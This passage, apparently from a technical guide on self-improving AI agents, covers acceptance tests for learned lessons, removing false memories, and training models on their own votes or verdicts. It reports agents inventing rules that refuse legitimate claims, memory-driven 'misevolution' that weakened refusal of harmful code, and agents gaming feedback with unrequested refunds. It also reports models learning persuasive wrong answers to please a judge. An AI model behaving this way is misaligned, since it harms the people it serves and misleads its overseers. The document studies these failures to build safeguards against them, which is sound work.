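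| Probes, all passed | Failure rate that 95% confidence can rule out | Chance that a lesson with a 1% failure rate passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Above 31% | 92% |
| 16 | Above 17% | 85% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% | 74% |
| 59 | Above 5% | 55% |
| 299 | Above 1% | 5% |

A builder who requires a lesson to pass all 59 probes would reject almost half of the lessons that fail only 1% of the time, as the last column shows. Allowing one failure in 93 probes gives the same 95% assurance that a lesson's failure rate is below 5%, and accepts about 76% of those good lessons.

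Tang and colleagues prove that their approach can control the real failure rate, but the proof covers a stricter rule than the one they used in their experiments. The stricter rule compares the upper confidence limit on the failure rate with δ, while the experiments compared the raw failure rate with δ. With δ set to 5% and only 16 probes, no lesson could pass the stricter rule.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to analysing such trials, advises them to ask how thoroughly researchers checked for harm, how many patients they followed and for how long. For an agent, 59 rewordings of one hotel bill are closer to one probe than to 59. The figure also applies only to the kinds of cases the probes represent. It applies only to a single lesson, too, because the chance of at least one mistake grows as the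 agent makes more changes.

The calculation no longer holds if the probes used to revise a lesson are also used to test it. Suppose an engineer narrows the hotel lesson to exclude card payments, then reruns it on the 16 falsification probes that exposed the problem. The lesson will almost certainly pass, because the engineer wrote the new condition to exclude those failures. Passing would therefore reveal almost nothing about exceptions the engineer hasn't foreseen. Tang and colleagues suggest either tuning the lesson on one set of probes and making the final decision on another, or adjusting the calculation to allow for every version the tuning might produce. With ten possible versions, the second approach would require 104 clean probes instead of 59.

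### What other acceptance rules let through

FGSE gives damage a veto, but a builder might accept some damage in return for a larger gain. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when such a trade is safe. If the agent fails a share Z of its tasks, a change raises the score on those tasks by g on average, and it shifts the score on the other tasks by at most d on average, the change is certain to help overall if

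Z × g > (1 − Z) × d

If an agent fails 10% of its tasks and d is 2 points, the change must add more than 18 points on the failed tasks. For an agent that fails 1%, no change could satisfy the condition, because even fixing every failure would add only 1 point overall, while the possible loss is 1.98. As an agent improves, the limit on damage must be tighter, and confirming the smaller gains takes more tests. The formula also treats all points as equal, but an extra correct hotel payment might not make up for a refused taxi fare.

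Many loops use simpler rules. One rule accepts any change that does not lower the score. It takes little compute and can keep preventive changes whose benefit has not yet appeared, but it also accepted the useless castling guard. A rule that required a higher score rejected the guard unless it was bundled with useful changes. Testing each change separately prevents such bundling from hiding a useless change, but it takes more runs, and a useless change can still score higher by chance.

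In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested changes on two sets of tasks. Their agent proposed changes after seeing its failures on one set and never saw its work on the other. To pass, a change had to leave the agent doing at least as well as before on both sets and better on at least one, usually over two attempts per task. This is a sensible guard against changes that fit only the failures the agent saw. But if chance alone moves each set's total score up or down equally often, a useless change would still pass about a quarter of the time.

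Final scores improved on both sets of tasks for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The improvement on the unseen tasks is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rule had already rejected any change that lowered the score on those tasks. The smallest gain, from 48.5% to 50.0%, is one extra success in 66 attempts. The largest, from 41.1% to 77.8% on AppWorld, is far too big for this selection to explain. An unbiased final score requires a third set of tasks that isn't used to decide which changes to keep.

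Some systems use a model to choose between versions. Wang and colleagues describe an optimiser that accepts an edit if a model picks the resulting runs as better. This works even for tasks that no program can score, but the model can let through a mistake that is persuasive or looks familiar. A model that would have made up the taxi rule might also pick the run in which the agent enforced it.

A human reviewer can catch a lesson that conflicts with an unwritten policy. Cai and colleagues point to MOSS, a system that changes an agent's source code, asks the user for approval before deployment, and restores the old version if the new one fails its health checks. Reviewing changes takes attention, and a reviewer who sees only the agent's explanation may approve a false lesson because it sounds reasonable. Showing the reviewer the probe results, particularly the cases that got worse, would make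 approval a better test.

| Acceptance rule | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The original failure stops | Overbroad lessons and lucky reruns | One or a few runs |
| Overall score is not worse | Anything without a measured effect | One evaluation per change |
| Overall score is better | Useless changes in a bundle, lucky runs, and harm outweighed by gains | Repeated evaluations |
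| No worse on two task sets, better on one | Lucky runs, and losses hidden within each set's total | Evaluations on both sets |
| A model prefers the new version | Plausible errors that the judging model shares | Model calls |
| A person approves | Errors that the explanation hides | Skilled attention and delay |
| Gain, falsification and regression limits | Harm outside the probes or invisible to the verifier | By default, 40 probes run with and without the lesson |

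Thorough testing can be expensive and slow. In the experiments by Tayebati and colleagues, the full system, including its continuous monitoring, cost 1.72 times as much as the plain agent and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. It scored higher in all 16 task comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically reliable. The researchers did not test an agent that kept every rule immediately, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the acceptance test. A simple check and an easy way to undo the change may be enough for a lesson that affects one low-stakes task, but a rule that can refuse payments warrants the full set of probes.

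### Work that no program can check

FGSE discards probes that its verifier cannot score, so it cannot test a lesson about, for example, the tone of an email. The safest default is not to commit such a lesson. Often, though, a script can check part of the work, such as whether the email went to the right person and gave the right amount. Lessons about the recipient or the amount can then go through the normal test.

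For the rest, people can label a small set of cases by hand, then use the labels as probes and to measure how often a model judge agrees with people. A builder should measure this agreement before relying on the judge, because in experiments by Tang and colleagues, replacing verifiers with an uncalibrated model judge raised harmful committed updates from 3.6% to 9.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the judge a task-specific checklist, but they caution that such a judge still cannot certify that the failure happened.

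Another option is to try the lesson on live work and see whether the failure returns. Tayebati and colleagues did this when they could not replay a session, for example on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Their program watched only the next three sessions and had no protected cases. It rejected no rules in the four Terminal-Bench runs. Three sessions are far too few to test a correction for an occasional failure. If a failure occurs in 10% of sessions, a lesson that does nothing will still be followed by three clean sessions 73% of the time. It would take 29 clean sessions to reduce that chance below 5%. During the trial, a person should also check whether the agent has become worse at other work, and the lesson should not control irreversible actions.

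### When the verifier is wrong

More probes reduce the effect of chance, but they do not correct a mistake in the verifier. Suppose someone mistakenly wrote in the expense agent's policy file that the company pays for only one taxi a day. The verifier would mark every refused return fare as correct, and the false taxi rule would pass 59 probes as easily as 16.

If a verifier misses some failures at random, the limit on real failures is the limit on recorded failures divided by the share of real failures the verifier catches. For example, if it catches half, a 5% limit on recorded failures means a 10% limit on real ones. But if the verifier never checks for one kind of harm, no number of clean probes can rule that harm out. The lesson about obeying urgent tool output helped the agent finish tasks, so a verifier that checked only for finished tasks might have approved it.

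While developing their system, Tayebati and colleagues found a subtler fault: the models that scored the agents' work wrongly penalised them for using the system's own read-only tools. In a sample of their explanations, the scorers blamed those tools 14% of the time and gave 31 unjustified scores of zero. After the researchers told the scorers to treat the tools as neutral, the rate of blame fell to 0.17% and the unjustified zeros fell to one, in a sample of 4,800. Under the original scoring, a rule telling the agent to stop consulting its own notes could have looked like an improvement.

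The probes can mislead in a similar way if they differ from real work. Tang and colleagues note that a mismatch can raise the real failure rate by as much as the two sets of cases differ. If the probes omit a kind of claim that makes up 10% of real work, a 5% limit could become 15%. A builder can compare recent work with the probes to find missing kinds of cases, and have a person check some of the verifier's passes as well as its failures. It also makes sense to submit a few lessons known to be false, such as the taxi rule. If the test accepts one, the builder should repair the verifier or the probes before letting the agent keep anything else.

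## Storing lessons and removing false ones

No acceptance test will stop every false lesson, and a lesson that was true when the agent stored it can become false later. Suppose the expense agent's currency tool is down for an hour. The agent tries it three times, gets three errors, and writes a note: "The currency tool does not work. Ask the employee for the exchange rate." The tool starts working again, but the agent no longer calls it, so its later logs contain no evidence against the note.

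### How long a false lesson can last

Unless a person steps in, the agent must occasionally ignore its note to discover that the tool works. If it retries the tool in a fraction r of the cases where it needs an exchange rate, the first retry comes after 1/r cases on average. For r = 5%, that is 20 cases, or four working weeks if the agent handles one foreign claim a day.

The wait for a retry can be much longer than the average. If the agent retries with probability r on each occasion, the chance of no retry in n occasions is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 5%, that is 36% after 20 occasions and still about 5% after 59. Retrying on every twentieth occasion takes the same number of retries on average and guarantees one by the twentieth. One retry may not be enough to show whether the note is wrong, though. If the tool fails 30% of the time, the first retry has a 30% chance of failing, which would seem to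 confirm the note.

Agents tend to correct the opposite mistake sooner, because an agent that wrongly trusts a tool keeps calling it and seeing errors. Lessons to avoid something, such as the taxi rule, therefore need scheduled retests more than lessons to do something. A refused taxi claim leaves no payment for an auditor to approve, so the only evidence against the rule may be an employee's complaint.

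In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm outdated memories can do. In their simulation, the correct choice of tool changed partway through without warning. After a complete reversal, an agent that kept every memory succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. Keeping only the latest successful choice for each kind of task also gave 21.0%, because the old choice stayed in place until a new one succeeded. Their system, which withdraws a memory when later results contradict it, reached 95.0%. Fixed programs made the decisions in this test, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how strongly a language model would be affected.

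They also derive a condition for when memory does more harm than good. If an agent retrieves an outdated memory with probability ξ and then follows it with probability η, memory lowers the success rate when

ξ × η > b

where b is the gain from the memories that are still correct. An agent that retrieves an outdated note on 60% of tasks and follows it half the time loses 30 percentage points, so its other notes have to add more than 30 for memory to be worthwhile.

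### How a deleted rule comes back

Deleting a false rule may not be enough, because of error reproduction, the cycle that could bring back the taxi rule from Tuesday's log. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe the path as

stored rule → trace → records chosen for review → new rule

Deleting the first rule also leaves behind any other rules already derived from its traces. Each of those descendants needs its own deletion.

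The researchers split the chance that a review stores another bad rule in this way into three parts:

chance per review = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the review reads a trace produced under a bad rule, α is the chance that it then writes a bad rule, and η (a different quantity from Zhou's η) is the chance that the system stores that rule. With invented values of 40%, 30% and 50%, the chance of storing a bad rule this way is 6% per review. At that constant rate, the chance of storing at least one in 30 nightly reviews is 84%. In practice the values would change as the memory changed, but the formula still shows where to intervene. A builder can keep affected traces out of the review, which makes q zero, or strengthen the entry test, which lowers η.

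### Discarding guidance after each task

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which keeps traces and outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the agent finds up to five traces of similar tasks and either reads them directly or has a model turn them into guidance. The guidance can cover useful actions, an overall strategy, or past mistakes to avoid. The agent uses this guidance for one task and then discards it.

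To choose among these four options, the agent looks up the results of ten similar past attempts and gives each option a score:

U = r + 0.5 × √(ln N ÷ n)

where r is the option's average reward, N is the number of attempts it looked up, and n is how many of them used this option. The second term favours options that the agent has rarely tried. Each extra call to a model to write guidance costs 0.05 of reward, so the agent has a reason to read the traces directly when guidance adds little.

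The researchers compared this design with three other kinds of memory on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and ScienceWorld (text-based school science tasks). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, they froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks. The table gives the final success rates, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| What the memory keeps | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | Average |
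|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Derived rules | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Both | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Traces, with temporary guidance | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence had the best score in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. With Gemma, Reflexion did slightly better on ALFWorld (98.0% against 97.3%), and keeping both traces and rules did better on ScienceWorld (56.3% against 54.1%). Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The benefit of Anti-Persistence seems to depend heavily on the model, since with Gemma its average lead over keeping both was only 0.6 points. It also used only slightly fewer model calls per task than keeping traces alone (9.3 against 9.5), and keeping traces alone used fewer calls in five of the nine combinations.

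A more direct comparison changed only whether the guidance was stored or discarded after use. Storing it lowered success with Llama by 28.0 points on ALFWorld and 12.3 on WebShop, and with Qwen by 3.3 and 6.7 points. This is decent evidence that storing the guidance did harm in these settings, but error reproduction is only one possible reason. An agent could also misapply guidance written for a different task, which would not involve any new rule.

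### The evidence for error reproduction

Bad rules may produce more bad rules, but the evidence is mainly correlational. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged a rule as bad if success on held-out tasks was at least 5 points lower when the agent retrieved the rule than when it did not. In most of the six settings, rules derived from traces produced under a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points for Llama on ALFWorld.

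Task difficulty could explain some of this, as the researchers acknowledge. If an agent retrieves some rules mainly on hard tasks, those rules will look harmful, and so will later rules about the same tasks. The researchers also did not recheck the rates against the detailed logs, and they report them without group sizes, so the 55-point gap could rest on very few rules.

They ran two controlled studies, neither of which tracked whether an error in one rule carried over to the next. In the first, Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 AppWorld tasks and succeeded on 23% without stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. With only 30 tasks, wrong skills meant about one fewer success than no skills, and correct skills meant about five more.

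In the second study, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new skill before the agent could store it. On WebShop, this raised the success rate of the rules-only memory from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved skills to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. A model's approval is a much weaker test than trying to break a lesson on new cases, so the result does not rule out that permanently keeping well-tested rules could help.

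Some rules are worth keeping. Du reports that Voyager, an agent that stores reusable skills, reached its milestones 15.3 times more slowly without its skill library. An agent that discards all its guidance has to work out the same reliable procedure each time. It can also repeat an error, because its traces still contain the actions it took under bad temporary guidance.

### Lessons that the agent ignores

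A stored lesson can affect behaviour only if the agent uses it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether four kinds of agents use their memories. They shuffled the steps of stored traces or swapped in traces from unrelated tasks. They also replaced written lessons with irrelevant statements or meaningless symbols. If an agent relies on a memory, these changes should affect its performance.

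Changing the agents' stored traces usually affected their performance, but changing their stored lessons usually did not. In one test on ALFWorld, a team of agents built on Qwen3-235B succeeded 78.4% of the time. Replacing its example traces with irrelevant ones cut this to 47.8%, while replacing its lessons with symbols only lowered it to 77.6%. Tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave broadly similar results. On some knowledge questions, neither kind of memory mattered much, probably because the models could already answer without it.

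The agent ReasoningBank stores only lessons. Removing them lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols had little effect and sometimes helped slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may have benefited from having a block of advice in its prompt, regardless of the content. Someone comparing runs with and without a lesson could therefore credit the lesson with a gain that any text would have produced. A third set of runs, with an irrelevant lesson of the same length, would reveal this.

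Some stored lessons, true or false, may therefore have no effect. A builder who adds a correct note about exchange rates cannot assume that the agent will act on it. If the correction matters, making the currency tool reject old rates is safer than relying on the note. A false note that was harmless with one model could also cause errors with another, so the builder should retest stored lessons when switching models.

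The experiments do not show that false lessons are generally safe. Symbols and irrelevant statements give an agent nothing to follow, whereas "refuse a second taxi claim" is a specific instruction. In the altered lesson printed in the study, error markers replace a few words but leave most of the advice readable. The AppWorld result also suggests that a specific, correct procedure can help a good deal.

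Zhao and colleagues also examined web tasks where the agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them. They sorted these failures into three types. On shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 45% were distraction from the user's goal, 32% were reliance on wrong assumptions, and 23% were conclusions reached too early. In one example, the agent had a lesson not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, so it skipped that step.

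That example is doubtful, however. The user asked about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. The run with the lesson reported an order from October 2022. The run without lessons gave an answer about an order that another example in the same study dates to May 2023, yet a model judged that run a success. A false verdict like this can make a useful lesson look harmful, so the three percentages are only a rough guide.

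### Harm from lessons that seem to work

A growing memory can also make an agent less safe even when no single lesson is obviously false. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term misevolution for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had learned. They then gave the model those strategies along with requests for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

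The strategies might all have been sound advice about fixing bugs, but reading pages of it may have led the model to treat every request as a coding problem. The comparison agent had no memory, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of adding a lot of coding text to the prompt. In either case, checking the lessons one at a time would probably miss the problem, so a builder should also run safety tests with the whole memory loaded.

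Shao and colleagues describe how agents can also learn harmful behavior from a success signal that omits something important. A customer service agent, for example, may notice that refunds earn high ratings and start offering them to people who never asked. The researchers wrote 40 sets of such past experiences, covering sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave each set to several leading models with a new request. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had earned good feedback over the one that served the people involved. Because the researchers wrote the experiences by hand, the study doesn't show how often agents accumulate biased experience in practice.

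*TAME* (2026) gives a formal account of how such shortcuts can come to dominate a memory that keeps whatever succeeds. A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose an agent offers unnecessary refunds in 10% of its conversations, and those conversations earn a good rating 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the others. If the agent saves only well-rated conversations and then offers unnecessary refunds at the rate found in its saved examples, the ratio of these conversations to the others is multiplied by 1.5 each round (0.9 ÷ 0.6). After six rounds, the agent would offer unnecessary refunds in 56% of its conversations.

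### Reviewing old notes against the logs

Offline review can repair some of these errors. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) presents dreaming, its process for reviewing past sessions, partly as a way to correct mistakes in memory. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, and Yang (2026), in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, summarize the experiments.

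In one case, Claude recorded the wrong location for a building in a game it was playing. It repeatedly followed the note into the same trap, even though, unlike the agent that avoided its currency tool, it kept meeting evidence that the note was wrong. The offline review compared the note with the original session logs, found the mistake and corrected the note, and Claude then got past that part of the game. The repair depended on having kept the logs. One case does not show how often such a review would introduce an error of its own.

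Models also differ in what they write to memory. While playing Pokémon Red, Claude Sonnet 3.7 created 413 memory files in 10,000 steps and won one badge. According to Yang, Claude Fable 5 kept nine files, mostly plans and tested rules, and won four badges (Lorica puts the number of files at ten). The newer model would probably have played better with any set of notes, so this is weak evidence that keeping fewer files helps. Yang also reports that memory helped less when a model was told to record only its failures, so agents that learn only from failures may benefit less from memory.

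A true lesson is also useless if the agent never finds it. Lorica describes an agent in a separate benchmark, Continual-ARC, that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded six memories before seeing each puzzle. The right rule was among those six on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it could have helped.

### What to keep, and for how long

The safest default is to keep the traces and derive guidance from them when a task needs it. A permanent rule makes sense when the agent needs it often and it has passed a demanding entry test. The agent should store the rule with enough information for someone to check it later. The record for the exchange-rate rule might look like this:

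| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Look up the exchange rate again before paying |
| Conditions | The claim is in a foreign currency, the rate is not dated today, and no card statement gives a rate |
| Source | The run and tool calls for the £212 hotel bill |
| Evidence | Correct payments in 9 of 10 replays with a current rate and 1 of 10 without, plus the entry-test results |
| Rules in use during the source run | None |
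| Retest | Every three months, and after any change to the model, the currency tool or the expenses policy |
| Expiry | Suspend the rule after six months without a retest |

The dates are only examples. A note about a broken tool might be worth retesting the next morning, since one harmless call to the tool can disprove it. Automatic expiry is risky for a rule that prevents serious harm, such as a ban on paying unverified accounts. When such a rule is overdue for a retest, the system should alert a person and leave the rule in force.

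Results from normal work can also trigger a withdrawal. The system built by Zhou and colleagues counts how many outcomes support a memory (s) and how many contradict it (f), then estimates its reliability as

(s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

The system withdraws a stored rule if its estimated success rate falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes. That check alone would be far too slow for a long-trusted rule, because it would take 49 contradictions in a row to withdraw a rule with 20 supporting outcomes. The system therefore also withdraws a rule if its recent success rate falls below 0.34, which takes only two contradictions in three outcomes. This faster check will sometimes remove a good rule. A rule that works 70% of the time has a 22% chance of failing at least twice in any three uses, so withdrawn rules should be easy to restore. Neither check helps with a rule that stops the agent from collecting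 outcomes, so such a rule needs a retest date.

Other common ways of clearing out memory are less suited to finding false rules. Ren and colleagues describe systems that delete entries the agent seldom uses, but an agent may use a false rule often. AutoRefine, one of the systems that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested, ranks rules by how often the agent retrieves them and how often it succeeds when it does. A rule that the agent retrieves mainly on easy tasks will score well even if it is false.

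### Withdrawing a rule and its descendants

Adding a correction beside the old rule may not be enough. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on 74 questions while showing them the correct, newer fact. When an outdated version of the fact replaced an unrelated memory, Qwen2.5's correct answers fell from 74 to 33, even though the prompt explained which fact was newer. Qwen3's fell only to 65. The agent should therefore not see the withdrawn rule during normal work.

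The taxi rule may also be stored in several wordings. *StaleBench* (2026) found that a memory system can edit only the entries its search returns. In one test, an update used a short form of a name, so the search missed the older entry under the full name and the outdated entry stayed in memory. A builder should therefore search for "cab", "same vendor" and "duplicate fare" as well as the rule's original sentence.

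Permanent deletion can also remove useful information. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that overwrite their memory with agents that only add to it. When agents overwrote their memory, a website's error message was still there four steps later in only 4.5% of runs. After a website rejected an invalid action, those agents repeated it 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that kept the message. Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems by moving a withdrawn memory to an archive, where people can inspect it but the agent does not retrieve it.

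To find the rules derived from a false one, the harness must record which rules were in the prompt during every run and which runs each new rule came from. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that shows which agent and session a memory came from and lets developers restore an earlier version. That log covers where each rule came from, but each run's log must also list the rules in its prompt, because a rule can influence sessions other than the one that produced it.

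With those records, the builder can list every run that had the false rule in its prompt and every later rule derived from those runs. Some of the later rules may be true, so suspending and retesting them is better than deleting them all. If the taxi rule was in every prompt for a month, excluding all of that month's traces would throw away a lot of good evidence. A review can instead leave out the agent's decisions and explanations and still use the receipts and payment records.

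The builder should also add Tuesday's return fare to the entry tests, with payment as the correct result. If a later review produces the taxi rule again, the rule will fail that test.

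## Training a model on its own verdicts

A false lesson such as the taxi rule is harder to inspect or delete in a model's weights than in a notes file. Training shifts billions of numbers slightly, and each shift mixes the effects of many examples, so nobody can identify the numbers that hold the taxi rule. A builder would see only that the agent refuses some fares. To remove the lesson, they could restore a copy of the model from before the training, but they would lose everything useful it has learned since. They could also train against the error and check that nothing else got worse. Ren and colleagues describe changes to weights as slower but more stable than changes to the harness, and that stability extends to false lessons.

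### Three ways for a model to reward itself

Most of this training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, and each answer receives a number called a reward. The training step then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In a simple version, the push on each answer, known as its advantage, is

advantage = reward of the answer − average reward of all answers to that problem

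An answer key or a test can supply the reward. When neither exists, a builder can compute a reward from the model's own output.

One such reward is a majority vote. The model answers the same problem n times, and its most common answer stands in for the answer key. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, used this reward to train models on test questions without seeing the correct answers. For an answer y, the reward is

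r(y) = 1 if y matches the most common final answer among the n samples, and 0 if not

Another is the model's confidence. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) measures confidence at one position from the k likeliest tokens:

C = −(ln P₁ + … + ln Pₖ) ÷ k

The confidence C is high when one token has nearly all the probability. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a C of 2.3, while 0.50 and 0.49 give 0.7.

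The model can also act as a judge, grading answers without an answer key. All three rewards help to the extent that the model's agreement, confidence or approval correlates with being right.

### Ten answers to one hotel bill

Suppose the expense agent works out the hotel payment ten times, and the correct amount is £200. In the first invented case below, seven answers are right, while in the second, six make the same mistake with the old exchange rate.

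| Case | Answers | Reward from the vote | Push from the vote | Push from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 7 say £200 | 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| | 3 give other amounts | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Majority wrong | 6 say £212 | 1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| | 4 say £200 | 0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

In the first case, training on the vote has exactly the same effect as training on an answer key. In the second, the vote reverses every update, making the mistake more likely and the correct answer less likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training on such a vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

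Voting fails more because wrong answers match than because they are common. If the six wrong answers had all been different amounts, £200 would have won with four votes.

Taking more samples does not fix a mistake that most of them share. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula for independent votes, under which adding votes makes the majority more reliable if each vote is right more than half the time. With two possible answers and a 60% chance that each vote is right, the majority is correct about 75% of the time with 11 votes and about 98% with 101. If the chance is 40%, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%, so adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

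A close vote is also unstable. If the agent answers £212 in 60% of its attempts on average and £200 in the rest, £200 would win about 17% of new ten-answer votes, and another 20% would tie. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each maths problem and found that very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. Moderately common answers could be right or wrong, and they produced many of the false rewards.

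### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, by majority vote for many hundreds of steps. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each and trained on its own votes. They ran this on three sets of problems and tested the model on separate competition questions.

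The model's peak test accuracy was roughly double its starting accuracy on all three training sets. On two of them, it matched the peak of a model trained with the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the final accuracy achieved with correct answers, then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training went through the problems more than twice.

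As test accuracy fell, the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text and then gave almost the same final answer to every question. This is more extreme than the hotel case, where the model repeats one mistake about one bill. The reward depends only on whether the answers to a problem agree, so a model that gives one answer to everything gets the maximum reward.

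The training can also stop before this happens. When all the answers to a problem agree, every reward equals the average of 1, so every push is zero. Shafayat and colleagues think this is why they saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Once the model settled on an answer to each problem, training stopped changing it. A large training set keeps supplying new problems on which the model's answers still differ. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports early success followed by collapse, and finds that small datasets prevent the collapse.

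Later work suggests the early gains depend on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several small Qwen and Llama models. Majority voting helped only the maths-specialised one. The general model Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. A confidence reward led to collapse in every setting tested. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four confidence-based rewards on programming problems. These also brought early benefits, but later risked reinforcing incorrect programs.

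Self-judging can fail without any visible collapse. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school maths with a model's verdict as the reward. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. The models had learned to write more persuasive wrong answers. Other models also accepted these answers, and a panel of judges from three model families passed 55% of them even though the judges had to agree unanimously. Zhou had suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning, which helps explain the very low accuracy. The pass rate can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers, so the possible gap is smaller for a more accurate model.

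In *Grad2Reward* (2026), however, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers to open-ended questions, including medical ones, did nearly as well as when a 30-billion-parameter one judged them.

### Why a wrong vote may do little harm

Majority voting works better than the hotel case suggests. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer over 64 attempts from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training had only made the model repeat its most common answer to each problem, the majority answers would hardly have changed.

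*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at whole batches. A training step adds up the updates from many problems and applies the sum to one shared set of weights. The paper measured how much a problem's own update contributed to the change in the model's output on that problem, and found it was less than 1%. In one batch of 256 problems, the vote was wrong on 76. The combined update still made correct answers more likely on an estimated 82% of those 76.

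Errors cancel in the sum if they point in unrelated directions. Suppose someone randomly reverses a share ε of the rewards from an answer key. The expected update is then

(1 − 2ε) × the correct update

When 30% of rewards are reversed, the expected step keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its normal size. Larger batches reduce the random error relative to the expected step, and a batch four times as large halves that error.

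Errors that follow a common rule add up instead. Wilson and colleagues compared several rewards on the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They estimated how closely each reward's expected update aligned with the correct update, on a scale from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Source of the reward | Share of rewards that were wrong | Agreement in direction |
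|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer key, rewards reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Answer key, rewards reversed by answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Answer key, rewards reversed by answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Most confident answer | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Answer length alone | Not applicable | −0.42 |

Two rewards with the same error rate can therefore have very different effects. This matters for an expense agent because its work is much less varied than a mixed batch of maths problems. If it uses old exchange rates on every foreign bill, its wrong votes will all push training in the same direction, and adding more foreign bills to the batch will not cancel them out.

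The account also covers only the start of training. Wilson and colleagues report runs up to step 20, long before the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. By step 20, training with correct answers had raised majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes had raised it only to 77.2%. The voting errors also built up slightly faster over successive steps than unrelated errors would.

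### Delaying the collapse

The simplest fix is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, with their correct answers. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other tests, so it could be used to decide when to stop. A set this small can reveal a collapse but not a slow decline, because its score varies by about four points by chance.

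They also trained on only the one-third of problems where the model's votes were most lopsided, which can be selected without an answer key. This delayed the collapse through three passes over the data and produced results comparable to those from training on all of DAPO with correct answers.

A builder can also take the votes from a fixed copy of the original model, which prevents the model in training from raising its reward by changing the vote. Shafayat and colleagues found this more stable than taking fresh votes from the model in training, and about as effective. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered much less of the correct update. The two teams used different models and measured different things, so a builder would have to test fixed votes on their own model.

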